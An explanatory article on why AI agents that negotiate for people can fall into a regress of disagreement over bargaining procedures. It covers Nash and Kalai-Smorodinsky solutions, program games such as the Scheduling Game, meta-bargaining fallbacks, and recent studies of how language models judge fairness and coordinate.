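# The regress of disagreement when AI agents bargain over how to bargain

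## Bargaining, incompatible demands and programs that read each other

A regress of disagreement can arise when two bargainers who cannot agree on an outcome try to agree on a procedure for choosing one, such as a rule of fairness, a mediator or a coin toss. Most procedures favour somebody, so the parties may dispute the procedure for the same reasons they disputed the outcome. Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems have taken up this problem from game theory because such systems may come to negotiate for people, firms and states, and because software can let the other side inspect its decision procedure before anyone acts, which human negotiators mostly cannot do.

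### Bargaining problems and two solutions

A bargaining problem is a situation with several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently, and a worse outcome if they fail to agree. The standard model, from Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, includes only the set S of payoff pairs that the parties could reach and the disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that express how a party ranks outcomes and gambles between outcomes. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas either party alone can bring about d by refusing.

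A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of efficient outcomes, which are those that allow no Pareto improvement. Two sensible parties should readily agree to leave an outcome below the frontier if someone offers them a definite improvement on it. They disagree about which point on the frontier to move to, because any move along it that makes one party better off makes the other worse off.

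A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from every bargaining problem. The Nash solution looks at the outcomes in which neither party falls below its disagreement payoff, and picks the one that maximises the product of the two gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

On this view, a deal is fair if switching to any other deal would reduce one party's gain by at least as large a percentage as it would increase the other's.

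Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different axioms and arrived at a different rule. Write a₁ and a₂ for the best payoff that each party could get in any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than d. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the highest feasible point at which

(x₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

Here a deal is fair when each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

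The two rules share three axioms: the outcome is efficient, a symmetrical problem gets a symmetrical answer, and the units used to measure each party's utility make no difference. They differ on the fourth. Nash required that the chosen agreement stay the same if some of the rejected ones become unavailable. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this with a requirement that a party never end up worse off when the set of possible agreements grows, as long as the best outcome the other party could hope for is unchanged. No rule can satisfy both requirements along with the three shared axioms, though both sound harmless.

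Kıbrıs gives an example in which the choice of bargaining solution changes what each side gets. The European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will keep on European goods during accession. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The Union's payoff from a deal is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t, so the candidate is more risk-averse. The Nash solution sets the tariff at 1/3, for payoffs of about 0.67 to the Union and 0.58 to the candidate. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets it at about 0.38, and each side gets about 0.62. The Union therefore has a reason to prefer Nash's axioms, while the candidate has a reason to prefer those of Kalai and Smorodinsky.

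A bargaining solution also doesn't guarantee that bargainers will reach the deal it selects. Nash derived his by assuming that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that they would agree to the fair bargain. Without that last assumption, the outcome is much less certain. In the simplest bargaining game, two players each demand a share of a pie at the same time, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) notes that the pie game has a continuum of equilibria, including 50-50, 70-30 and 80-20 splits.

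### The Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses a smaller example, the Scheduling Game, to test programs that can renegotiate a failed bargain. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In the game, two people each send an AI assistant to set a meeting time. Each assistant names one of three slots, and the meeting takes place only if both name the same one. Each cell of the payoff table gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

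| | Agent 2: slot 1 | Agent 2: slot 2 | Agent 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The disagreement point is (0,0). Meeting at slot 1 or slot 2 is efficient, but meeting at slot 3 is not, because moving to slot 1 would give agent 1 two more units without reducing agent 2's payoff. All three meetings are Nash equilibria, since an agent that switches alone gets 0. There are also equilibria in which the agents randomise. In one, each names its own favourite slot with probability 3/4 and the other's favourite with probability 1/4. They then meet with probability 3/8 and get 3/4 each on average, which is less than either would get if both always named the other agent's favourite slot.

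The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions agree here. If the agents can toss a shared coin to choose between slot 1 and slot 2, each expects a payoff of 2, and both solutions select that outcome. Any failure in this game therefore doesn't require a conflict between the two ideas of fairness.

### Commitments in code

Suppose agent 1 announces that it will take slot 1 or nothing. If agent 2 ignores this and settles on slot 2, agent 1 gets a payoff of 1 by going along and 0 by holding out. Agent 2 can work this out in advance, so the announcement may not influence it. A commitment is credible if the other side has good reason to believe the party will carry it out, even when doing so hurts that party. People make commitments credible with contracts, deposits and reputations. A program can do so by showing its code, provided that the code shown is the code that will run.

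Theorists model this with a program game, in which players simultaneously submit programs. Each program takes the other programs' source code as input and returns an action, which here is a slot.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how much this can change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets no more than the mutual-defection payoff, so neither has a reason to deviate. A single stray character defeats exact matching, but other designs avoid this problem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer,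 2024) studies programs that simulate the opponent instead of comparing texts. Each program has a small chance of acting without simulating, which prevents two of them from simulating each other forever.

Program games have too many equilibria to settle a bargaining problem. Tennenholtz proved that their equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that players can produce in the original game and that give each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. In the Scheduling Game, each agent's threat point is 3/7. If the opponent names the agent's favourite slot with probability 1/7 and each of the other two with probability 3/7, the agent can't earn more than 3/7 on average. All three meetings pay each agent more than this, as does the wasteful randomising that pays 3/4 each. Transparency therefore lets both agents enforce a deal but does not determine which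 deal they should enforce.

Until recently, this was all theory about programs written by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play games of this kind. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had models predict, from the source code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled all variable and function names. In another experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds, and saw the opponent's previous program before each rewrite. These results are decent evidence that the setting is more than a thought experiment, but they don't fully match the theory. It assumes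 that programs read each other without error and that they read the opponent's current program, whereas the models made mistakes and the agents saw only the previous program when writing their own.

### How both agents end up with nothing

In a Nash equilibrium each player's choice is the best reply to what the others actually do. That is a lot to ask of two agents who have never met and who must submit their programs at the same moment. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore work with a weaker notion, subjective equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given that player's own beliefs about the others, which may be wrong. In symbols, agent i has a probability distribution βᵢ over the programs that agent j might submit, and submits the program pᵢ that maximises

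E[Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ)], with pⱼ drawn from βᵢ

The idea comes from *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). Players often lack objective knowledge of the game and their opponents, so Kalai and Lehrer wanted to use each player's own assessment instead. Their version for repeated games, in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, also requires the play that results from the strategies to match what each player expected to see, so that experience never contradicts anyone's beliefs. The one-shot program game drops this condition because there is no earlier play that could contradict those beliefs.

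In the Scheduling Game, suppose agent 1 considers two programs that agent 2 might plausibly submit. One is "always slot 2". The other names slot 1 if the opposing program is "always slot 1", and otherwise names slot 2. A competent designer could well choose this conditional program, because it names agent 2's favourite slot against any program that might also name it, and avoids a collision with one that never will.

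The payoffs from agent 1's main options against these two possibilities are as follows, with agent 1's payoff first. Agent 1's conditional program is the mirror image of agent 2's.

| Agent 1 submits | Agent 2 submitted the conditional program | Agent 2 submitted "always slot 2" |
|---|---|---|
| "always slot 1" | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| its own conditional program | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| "always slot 2" | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

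Let q be the probability agent 1 assigns to agent 2 submitting the conditional program. Agent 1's expected payoff is then 3q from "always slot 1", 1 − q from its own conditional program, and 1 from giving way. No other program can earn more than 1, because agent 2 names slot 1 only when it reads the exact text "always slot 1", and agent 1 gets at most 1 when agent 2 names slot 2. So agent 1 should submit "always slot 1" whenever q is above one third. If it thinks agent 2 is as likely to be flexible as stubborn, q is one half, well above that threshold.

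Agent 2 faces the same game with the slots swapped. If it holds the matching belief, it submits "always slot 2". Each program receives the other's code but does not use it. Agent 1 names slot 1 and agent 2 names slot 2, so the meeting does not happen and both get 0.

Either agent could have saved the meeting by submitting a program that responded to the other's code. But in this game the agent whose program responds gives way, so each preferred that the other do it. The ability to read code even made the stubborn program more attractive, because stubbornness benefits an agent only if the other side can see it in time to adjust.

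This is consistent with what Tennenholtz proved. A payoff of 0 is below the threat point of 3/7, so no Nash equilibrium of the program game can end at (0,0), and once each agent saw what the other had submitted, it would wish it had given way. "Always slot 1" and agent 2's conditional program are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium, which pays (3,1). "Always slot 2" and agent 1's conditional program form another, which pays (1,3). Both equilibria are efficient, but the agents reached neither, because each played its part in the one it preferred and wrongly expected the other to give way.

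DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that subjective equilibrium is a weak concept because it allows any beliefs at all. The example, in which two agents hold mistaken beliefs, shows that failure is possible but not that it is likely. A clever agent might notice that its counterpart is reasoning in the same way and stop counting on it to be flexible, but the two could still fail to meet. If both agents conclude that the other will be stubborn and both give way, agent 1 names slot 2 and agent 2 names slot 1, so they miss each other again. If both submit the conditional program, neither program finds the text that would make it yield, and they fail to meet just as the stubborn programs did. Two programs that always name slot 3 would meet, with payoffs of (1,1), and two that defer to the same coin toss would average (2,2), but either kind of program helps its owner only if the other agent has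 chosen the same kind.

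## The argument that disagreement returns one level up

The meta-level is the stage at which agents choose a procedure to settle their dispute. Four premises lead to the conclusion that the same dispute can return there:

1. The parties rank the efficient outcomes differently.
2. Each party can foresee which outcome each procedure would produce, and judges procedures by their outcomes. The parties therefore rank the procedures differently too.
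3. They do not already share a procedure for choosing between procedures.
4. If they fail to agree on a procedure, they get the payoffs of the original disagreement point.

If all four premises hold, choosing a procedure is itself a bargaining problem. The parties could look for a procedure for choosing the procedure, but if the premises hold there too, they face another bargaining problem, and so on without end. They might still agree at any level, just as they might have agreed at the start. The argument shows only that moving up a level gives them no reason to think agreement is more likely.

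The puzzle dates back to at least 1972, when *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process* asked how a group should pick the rule by which it will pick a rule for its decisions, and remarked that this looks like an infinite regress. The essay separates three settings: justifying a decision, advising someone on which rule to support, and predicting which rules a group is likely to agree on. An answer in one setting may not help in another. For example, a philosopher might prove that a rule is the most just, but a party that does badly under it could still refuse to sign. The four premises belong to the third setting because they are about what the parties will agree on.

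### Choosing between two rules

Suppose two agents can reach any pair of non-negative payoffs (u₁, u₂) that satisfies

u₂ ≤ 10 and u₂ ≤ 20 − 2u₁

and that both get 0 if they fail to agree. The efficient outcomes lie on the straight line from (5, 10) to (10, 0).

The Nash solution maximises u₁ × u₂. Along the line this product is u₁(20 − 2u₁), which is largest when u₁ is 5, so the Nash solution is (5, 10). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 10 for both agents, so their payoffs are equal, and the highest feasible point with equal payoffs is about (6.67, 6.67).

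Agent 1 therefore argues for Kalai-Smorodinsky and agent 2 for Nash, and each can cite respectable axioms. Their demands are incompatible, because if agent 1 gets 6.67, agent 2 can get at most 6.67, and it is asking for 10.

Now the agents bargain over the rule instead, and each names one. If they name the same rule, they carry out the outcome it selects. Otherwise, they get nothing. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

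| | Agent 2: Kalai-Smorodinsky | Agent 2: Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 6.67, 6.67 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: Nash** | 0, 0 | 5, 10 |

Both ways of matching are efficient equilibria, but the agents rank them in opposite orders, and a mismatch is worse for both. This is another bargaining problem, with the same structure as the Scheduling Game without its third slot. It also has a wasteful equilibrium in which the agents randomise. Agent 1 names Kalai-Smorodinsky with probability 3/5, and agent 2 does so with probability 3/7. They then match slightly less than half the time, and their expected payoffs are about 2.86 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. Each agent would get more if they always matched, even on the rule it likes less (5 for agent 1 and 6.67 for agent 2).

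### When the premises fail

If the agents ranked all the outcomes alike, they would have nothing to bargain over and the regress would never start. The first premise is therefore true of every bargaining problem by definition. The step from outcomes to procedures can fail, however, because two procedures may select the same outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select the shared coin toss, so agents considering only those two rules would not disagree about which to use.

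Research on voting shows that procedures can also converge at a higher level. A group that disagrees about its voting rule can vote on the rule, with each member backing the rule that elects their preferred candidate. But the group then needs a rule for counting that vote, and another for choosing the counting rule. Suzuki and Horita say that this regress converges if, at some level, every rule on the menu of options ends up selecting the same candidate. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) proves that for some menus of three well-known rules, such as Borda, Hare and Black, convergence is practically certain in a very large electorate, provided that voters break ties between equivalent rules suitably. With a menu of plurality, Borda and anti-plurality, there is a small probability of deadlock.

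This result is of little help to two bargainers. The proof relies on one camp being larger than the other once only two candidates are left. It sets aside exact ties because they are very rare among many voters, but two agents that want different things are always tied, one against one.

The foresight premise fails more easily. A post on the economics website Econlib explains how the economist James Buchanan thought people could agree on rules out of self-interest. His standard example is liability for accidents. People know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause the next accident or be harmed by it, so nearly everyone could accept the same liability rule.

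The dispute over the two bargaining rules can disappear in the same way. Suppose the agents must choose a rule before they learn which of them will be in agent 1's position and which in agent 2's, and that each would value the payoffs in either position as listed. With even odds, each expects 7.5 from Nash and 6.67 from Kalai-Smorodinsky, so both choose Nash. They can also agree when the odds are somewhat uneven. An agent with probability r of ending up in agent 1's position expects 10 − 5r from Nash, which is more than 6.67 as long as r is below two thirds. If r is above two thirds for one agent, that agent prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky and the dispute returns.

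Parties may often know whom a rule will favour. A lecturer on constitutions, writing for Econlib (2010), argues that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages, and cites the US Constitution as evidence. If that is right, the people who write constitutions usually know whom the rules will favour. Two agents who are already in a dispute and can see the payoffs surely know it too. They are more likely to be uncertain if they commit to a rule before they know what they will be arguing about.

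Parties may also disagree about a rule because they predict its effects differently. Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, divide a person's preference for a rule into their interests and their theory of what the rule will do. Discussion can help when theories differ. If agent 2 opposed Kalai-Smorodinsky because it had miscalculated its payoff, agent 1 could show it the arithmetic. In the example, both agents calculate their payoffs correctly, and their interests still conflict.

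The argument assumes that the agents share no procedure for choosing procedures, and the regress stops at any level where that assumption is false. Two companies whose contract names an arbitrator don't have to bargain over how to settle a dispute. Agents from separate developers may have no such contract, and a shared commitment to "fair norms" might not replace one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) describes higher-order norms, which tell agents how to deal with disagreement about norms, but its framework lets these differ between agents too. Requiring unanimity doesn't help two bargainers, since either can already refuse.

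The agents could toss a coin to choose between the two rules, but they would prefer different odds. With a fair coin, agent 1 would expect about 5.83 and agent 2 about 8.33. Every increase in the chance of Kalai-Smorodinsky helps agent 1 and hurts agent 2, so they rank the possible coins in opposite orders. Agent 2 might ask for a coin loaded towards Nash because Nash produces the larger total, 15 against 13.33. Agent 1 can reply that the total means nothing, because the two agents' utilities have no common unit. Perhaps they would settle on the fair coin because it stands out, though neither agent likes it best.

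Economists have designed more elaborate mechanisms that take the bargaining solution each party supports and return an outcome. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* reports that in van Damme's game, and in a different mechanism by Chun, only one solution is always an equilibrium choice. It also finds faults in both mechanisms. Marco Gil, Peris Ferrando and Subiza Martínez (1995), in *A mechanism for meta-bargaining problems*, propose another for two agents whose ideas of a just outcome differ. Any of these mechanisms would end the dispute if both agents had already accepted it, but the agents could disagree about which to use. The same disagreement can arise even over improvements that benefit everyone, when each party prefers a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call this the SPI selection problem.

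### A better fallback

The agents can do most about the last premise, that failure to agree on a procedure returns them to the original disagreement point. Suppose both accept that one of the two rules should apply but disagree about which. Agent 1 gets at least 5 under either rule, and agent 2 gets at least 6.67. The pair (5, 6.67) is feasible, so they could instruct their programs to carry it out whenever they name different rules. Neither agent could then get less than that. The most that a mismatch could lose them falls from 6.67 to 1.67 for agent 1 and from 10 to 3.33 for agent 2.

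This removes most of the danger, but it also changes how the agents should play. When a mismatch left both with nothing, an agent that expected the other to hold out had a reason to give way. Now agent 1 gets 5 whether it gives in to Nash or holds out against it, and agent 2 gets 6.67 whether it gives in to Kalai-Smorodinsky or not. Neither loses anything by holding out, and each gains if the other yields. Presumably both hold out and end up at (5, 6.67), which is safe but inefficient. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* raises a general form of this worry, that agents may demand more to begin with if they expect an arrangement to soften conflict. It compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

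The floor also depends on the list having only two rules. If agent 1 may add a rule that gives it its best payoff, the outcome (10, 0) joins the list and the floor drops to (5, 0), which guarantees agent 2 nothing. Accepting a short list is already a partial agreement, which the agents could fail to reach. The list might be short in practice. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that researchers have probably already found the most plausible solutions, because so much has been written on bargaining. That seems a fair guess about what theorists will find plausible, but it is a less reliable guide to what an agent will propose when it could gain from an odd rule.

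### Three courses the regress can take

The harm the regress does depends on how much the parties still stand to lose at each level. This potential loss, or stake, is the difference between what each party could get from the options under discussion and what it gets if they fail to agree.

If failure at every level leads back to the original disagreement point, agents that argue about the outcome, then about the bargaining rule, and then about how to weight a coin risk the same loss each time. Adding levels gives them more chances to agree but doesn't reduce the loss if they fail.

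The stake can instead shrink towards zero. Starting from the floor of (5, 6.67), the agents could bargain again over what is left, with the floor as their new disagreement point. The remaining gains form a triangle whose outer edge runs straight from (5, 10) to (6.67, 6.67). Both rules select the midpoint of this edge, about (5.83, 8.33). Any rule that obeys the three axioms they share must select the same point, because rescaling the payoffs makes the triangle symmetrical. If the agents know that this second round will follow a mismatch, each does best to hold out for its own rule whatever the other does, and they reach an efficient compromise when both hold out.

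In other problems, the two rules may keep disagreeing about what remains. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, analyse a procedure for two players who propose different solutions. Each stage improves the disagreement point, which reaches the Pareto frontier in the limit. Players who stopped after enough stages would therefore lose very little, but they would first have to accept the procedure.

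The stake can also shrink at every level without ever getting near zero. If an agent gains 1 unit in the first round and its gain then halves each round, its total gain never exceeds 2, even if the frontier is 5 units away. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that repeated renegotiation can stall in a similar way. Both agents gain in every round, but for some beliefs they finish barely above a guaranteed minimum, because each expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round and so makes only tiny concessions itself.

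A shrinking stake benefits the agents only if it shrinks because the fallback has improved. If each round of argument instead destroyed a tenth of the surplus, the agents would have less to lose each time, but both would be worse off.

### Endless recursion and pure coordination

Programs that read each other can fall into a different regress, even if they have identical goals. Often a program should do its part in a joint plan only if the other program does too. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that in a naive version of this, each program has to call the other, which leads to infinite recursion. Programs can avoid this by checking whether their texts match exactly, or by occasionally moving without simulating the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that all programs halt when they meet. But programs that halt can still give many different answers, and the agents may want different ones.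 In the Scheduling Game, if one program always picks slot 1 and the other always picks slot 2, both halt immediately but the meeting doesn't happen.

A pure coordination problem is also easy to mistake for a bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues define a coordination problem as a game with several efficient equilibria, in which players get an inefficient outcome if they disagree about which one they are playing. The players' interests among those equilibria are identical in a pure coordination problem but conflict in a bargaining problem.

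Suppose two agents must each choose one of two message formats, and each gets 5 if they choose the same one and 0 if they don't. If both choose at random, they will fail half the time. Either agent can fix this by announcing a format, because the other has no reason to object. An announcement works less well in the game of naming rules. If agent 1 announces Kalai-Smorodinsky, agent 2 has a reason to announce Nash and see who gives way.

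It can be hard to tell which kind of problem the agents face. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that each list the outcomes they would accept in place of a failed bargain. When the lists have several outcomes in common, the programs need a selection function, a rule that picks one of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this function is not a further bargaining problem, though it looks like one. The players could reach any outcome that one function would pick under any other function too, by shortening their lists until only that outcome is left in common. They therefore have no reason to reject whichever function someone names first, and the choice resembles agreeing on a programming language.

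This argument has a gap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the same outcomes are attainable under every selection function, but they only assume that players would expect the same results from all of them. An agent might expect its counterpart to submit the same list whichever function they use. It would then care a good deal about which function they chose, and if the other agent wanted a different one, they would be bargaining again.

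## Whether AI agents would hold different ideas of fairness

The agents would not have disagreed over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules if both had arrived with the same rule. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers separately train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. A welfare function combines both parties' payoffs into a single score for each outcome, and an agent trained on it treats the highest-scoring outcome as the fair one.

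Normative disagreement differs from a conflict of interest. An agent that supports Kalai-Smorodinsky only because it gets 6.67 instead of 5 would support Nash if the two agents swapped positions. An agent with a fixed idea of fairness would keep its rule even when another rule would give it more, so two agents with the same fixed idea could settle at once even though their interests conflict. A shared idea of fairness therefore stops the regress only if agents act on it when they would get more under a different rule.

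### Why differences might last

Suppose two agents must each choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. A developer who wants the largest total payoff would train an agent to choose B, while one who cares most about the worse-off party would train it to choose S. Using a fair coin toss to decide whether both choose B or both choose S gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which maximises the product of the gains, as the Nash solution requires. Stastny and colleagues use a similar game to argue that developers could reasonably differ over which of these outcomes is fair, and that their agents could fail to cooperate after deployment as a result.

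Fairness does rule out some outcomes. If the two efficient outcomes were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function (one that ignores which agent gets which payoff) would select (1, 11). In a symmetrical game such as the Scheduling Game, a shared coin toss is acceptable under any of the usual impartial views. Normative disagreement arises only in asymmetrical games, but most real negotiations are presumably asymmetrical.

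Better reasoning might not remove the difference. B is the best reply to B and S is the best reply to S, so a fully rational agent could choose either. Its choice should depend on its prior beliefs about the other agent, as it did in the Scheduling Game. Two developers who train their agents against different opponents could easily give them different beliefs, which may not lead to compatible choices.

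Agents with limited computing time may also apply the same rule and get different answers. In the earlier problem, the efficient outcomes run from (5, 10) to (10, 0). Both agents now support Kalai-Smorodinsky, but agent 2 searches only some of the possible agreements and finds none that pays agent 1 more than 8. It calculates a fair outcome of about (6.15, 7.69), while agent 1, after a full search, calculates (6.67, 6.67). Agent 1 therefore wants 6.67 and agent 2 wants 7.69, but no possible agreement gives them both what they want. This error wouldn't change the Nash solution, which stays the same when agreements it doesn't select are left out, but a wrong estimate of the disagreement point can change it. The agents could correct such mistakes by comparing calculations, if they trusted each other's figures.

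### Why agents might converge

Language models learn from much the same public text, so they share a stock of conventions. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests that designers make use of this by publishing the theory behind an institution, which would make agents more likely to refer to it and act as the designers intended. The study found near-perfect truth-telling in random serial dictatorship, a procedure in which participants pick in a random order. But honesty is each participant's best move there whatever the others do, and bargaining offers no such move. The public text on bargaining also presents both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, so models that have read all of it may know the same arguments but favour different solutions.

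An equal split is the obvious candidate for a shared fallback rule. In negotiations over shared resources, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that both agents asked for identical quantities in 12.5% of rounds, ranging from 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models seem to share the convention, but they usually didn't follow it. Almost half of the equal splits were inefficient because the agents' projects called for unequal amounts.

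Agents might also reason their way to a common rule by each picking the one it expects the other to find most salient, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) used a game in which two players simultaneously assign disks on a board to one player or the other, and both incur a penalty for every disk on which they clash. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative player. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier agents struggle to coordinate even in minimal settings, largely because they are poor at understanding the coordination problem and at reasoning about their partner's beliefs. Agents like these can't rely much on salience, though better models might.

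### Agents trained apart in 2021

Stastny and colleagues tested how agents that learned by trial and error play with agents they had not trained with. Two of their four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, are social dilemmas with one evident way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a player gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was in that other player's colour. The remaining two games are asymmetrical bargaining problems. One repeats a game like the choice between B and S. The other is a variant of the Coin Game with a coin that the players can only collect together and that benefits one of them more. Collecting it every time gives the largest total, but the payoffs are more equal if the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a different coin for itself.

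The researchers used two learning algorithms. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the other learns, and has no assigned welfare function. The other algorithm, a form of tit-for-tat called amTFT, finds the joint behaviour that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes an opponent that departs from that behaviour. Some amTFT agents maximised the total payoff, and others maximised the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

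Agents played either the partner they had trained with (self-play) or an agent from a separate training run (cross-play). A pair's score was the share it achieved of the possible gain over the disagreement point, measured by whichever welfare function gave the highest value. A pair could therefore score the full 1 by satisfying either idea of fairness, while a pair that never matched in the B-or-S game scored 0.

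In the social dilemmas, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, cross-play lowered scores mildly when the agents had the same welfare function and strongly when they had different ones. The amTFT result is not very surprising, since the researchers had built in the disagreement. The LOLA results are more informative because nobody had told those agents what was fair. In the B-or-S game, independently trained LOLA agents settled on different efficient outcomes and failed to coordinate when paired. In the bargaining Coin Game, however, most LOLA runs ended near the egalitarian outcome, and pairing those that leaned slightly towards the largest total with the rest caused little extra failure.

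Disagreement did further damage when agents mistook it for cheating. In the bargaining Coin Game, amTFT agents sometimes punished an opponent that was only pursuing a different impartial welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also prove that in some repeated games, two agents that permanently punish deviations can reach a stage after which neither gets more than its threat point.

Their remedy was to give an agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. If the opponent seems to be following a different function, the agent draws again from its own set, and it punishes only real defection. In the B-or-S game, these agents came close to the Pareto frontier and failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

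The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that will accept either welfare function ends up following the inequality-averse one whenever its opponent accepts nothing else. Developers therefore have a reason to send agents with short lists of acceptable welfare functions, and if both do so, the agents may have none in common. An agent could penalise unfair demands, but it would first have to decide which demands are unfair.

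The 2021 agents learned each game from scratch and had read nothing, so these experiments could not test whether shared text brings agents together.

### What language models choose as fair

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known human experiment, using language models in place of the people. Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before its members learned which income class they would be in. If a human group failed to agree, a random draw set its payoffs. The table shows how many groups chose each principle, including separate runs with Chinese and US models.

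| Principle | Human groups | AI groups, main run | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest income for the worst-off | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a cap on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In the main run, the AI groups converged more than people did, but the consensus weakened when the researchers changed the models. Among groups that reached agreement, a randomly chosen Chinese-model group and US-model group would have chosen the same principle only 47% of the time. The difference between countries doesn't explain all of this, because two Chinese-model groups would have matched only 48% of the time. More groups also failed to agree when the researchers described the agents' personas in Spanish (15 of 34) than in English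 (4 of 34).

No agent knew whom a principle would favour, and agents that know their positions would probably disagree more.

Studies comparing AI models with people give the case for convergence some support, but less than they seem to. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen studies and found that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to a Nash equilibrium than human players. These tendencies can conflict. For example, if one player proposes how to split a pie and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing, a proposer that cares about fairness might offer half, while one that follows the standard equilibrium reasoning would offer almost nothing.

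Models also differ over what makes a division fair. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) had people and models allocate goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose envy-free allocations, in which nobody would prefer another person's share, in 51.1% of its responses, compared with 43.8% for people. No other model exceeded the human figure. People tend to prefer allocations that minimise inequality, but the models rarely chose an equal allocation unless it had some other merit.

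Some models may differ even in their willingness to cooperate. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) put copies of the same model in groups where each could contribute up to 20 tokens, without communication or a manager. Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek agents 64% and Qwen agents 0%. These figures measure cooperation, not fairness, but they are evidence against the idea that similar training text is enough to produce similar conduct.

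### Choosing which agent to send

Someone who can't control what a model treats as fair can still choose which model bargains for them. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice as a game in which each player selects an agent and the payoffs come from how the selected agents do when they negotiate with each other. The agents divided a set of items that they valued differently. The study covered nine language-model variants, simple rule-based strategies, and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

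Smithline and colleagues estimated the payoffs of this larger game and found its equilibria. They judged the agents by regret (how much a player could gain by switching), total welfare, and freedom from envy. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Prompts with more strategic guidance reduced blatant mistakes.

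The Tough strategy resembles "always slot 1" in the Scheduling Game, and if two players each expect the other to send a pliable model, both may send a rigid one. Choosing agents can therefore reproduce the original dispute at the meta-level, unless something like a mediator helps the players coordinate. *CoopEval* (2026) includes similar payoff tables for choosing between models in social dilemmas. Neither kind of table shows whether an agent accepted a lopsided deal because it thought the deal fair or because it negotiated badly.

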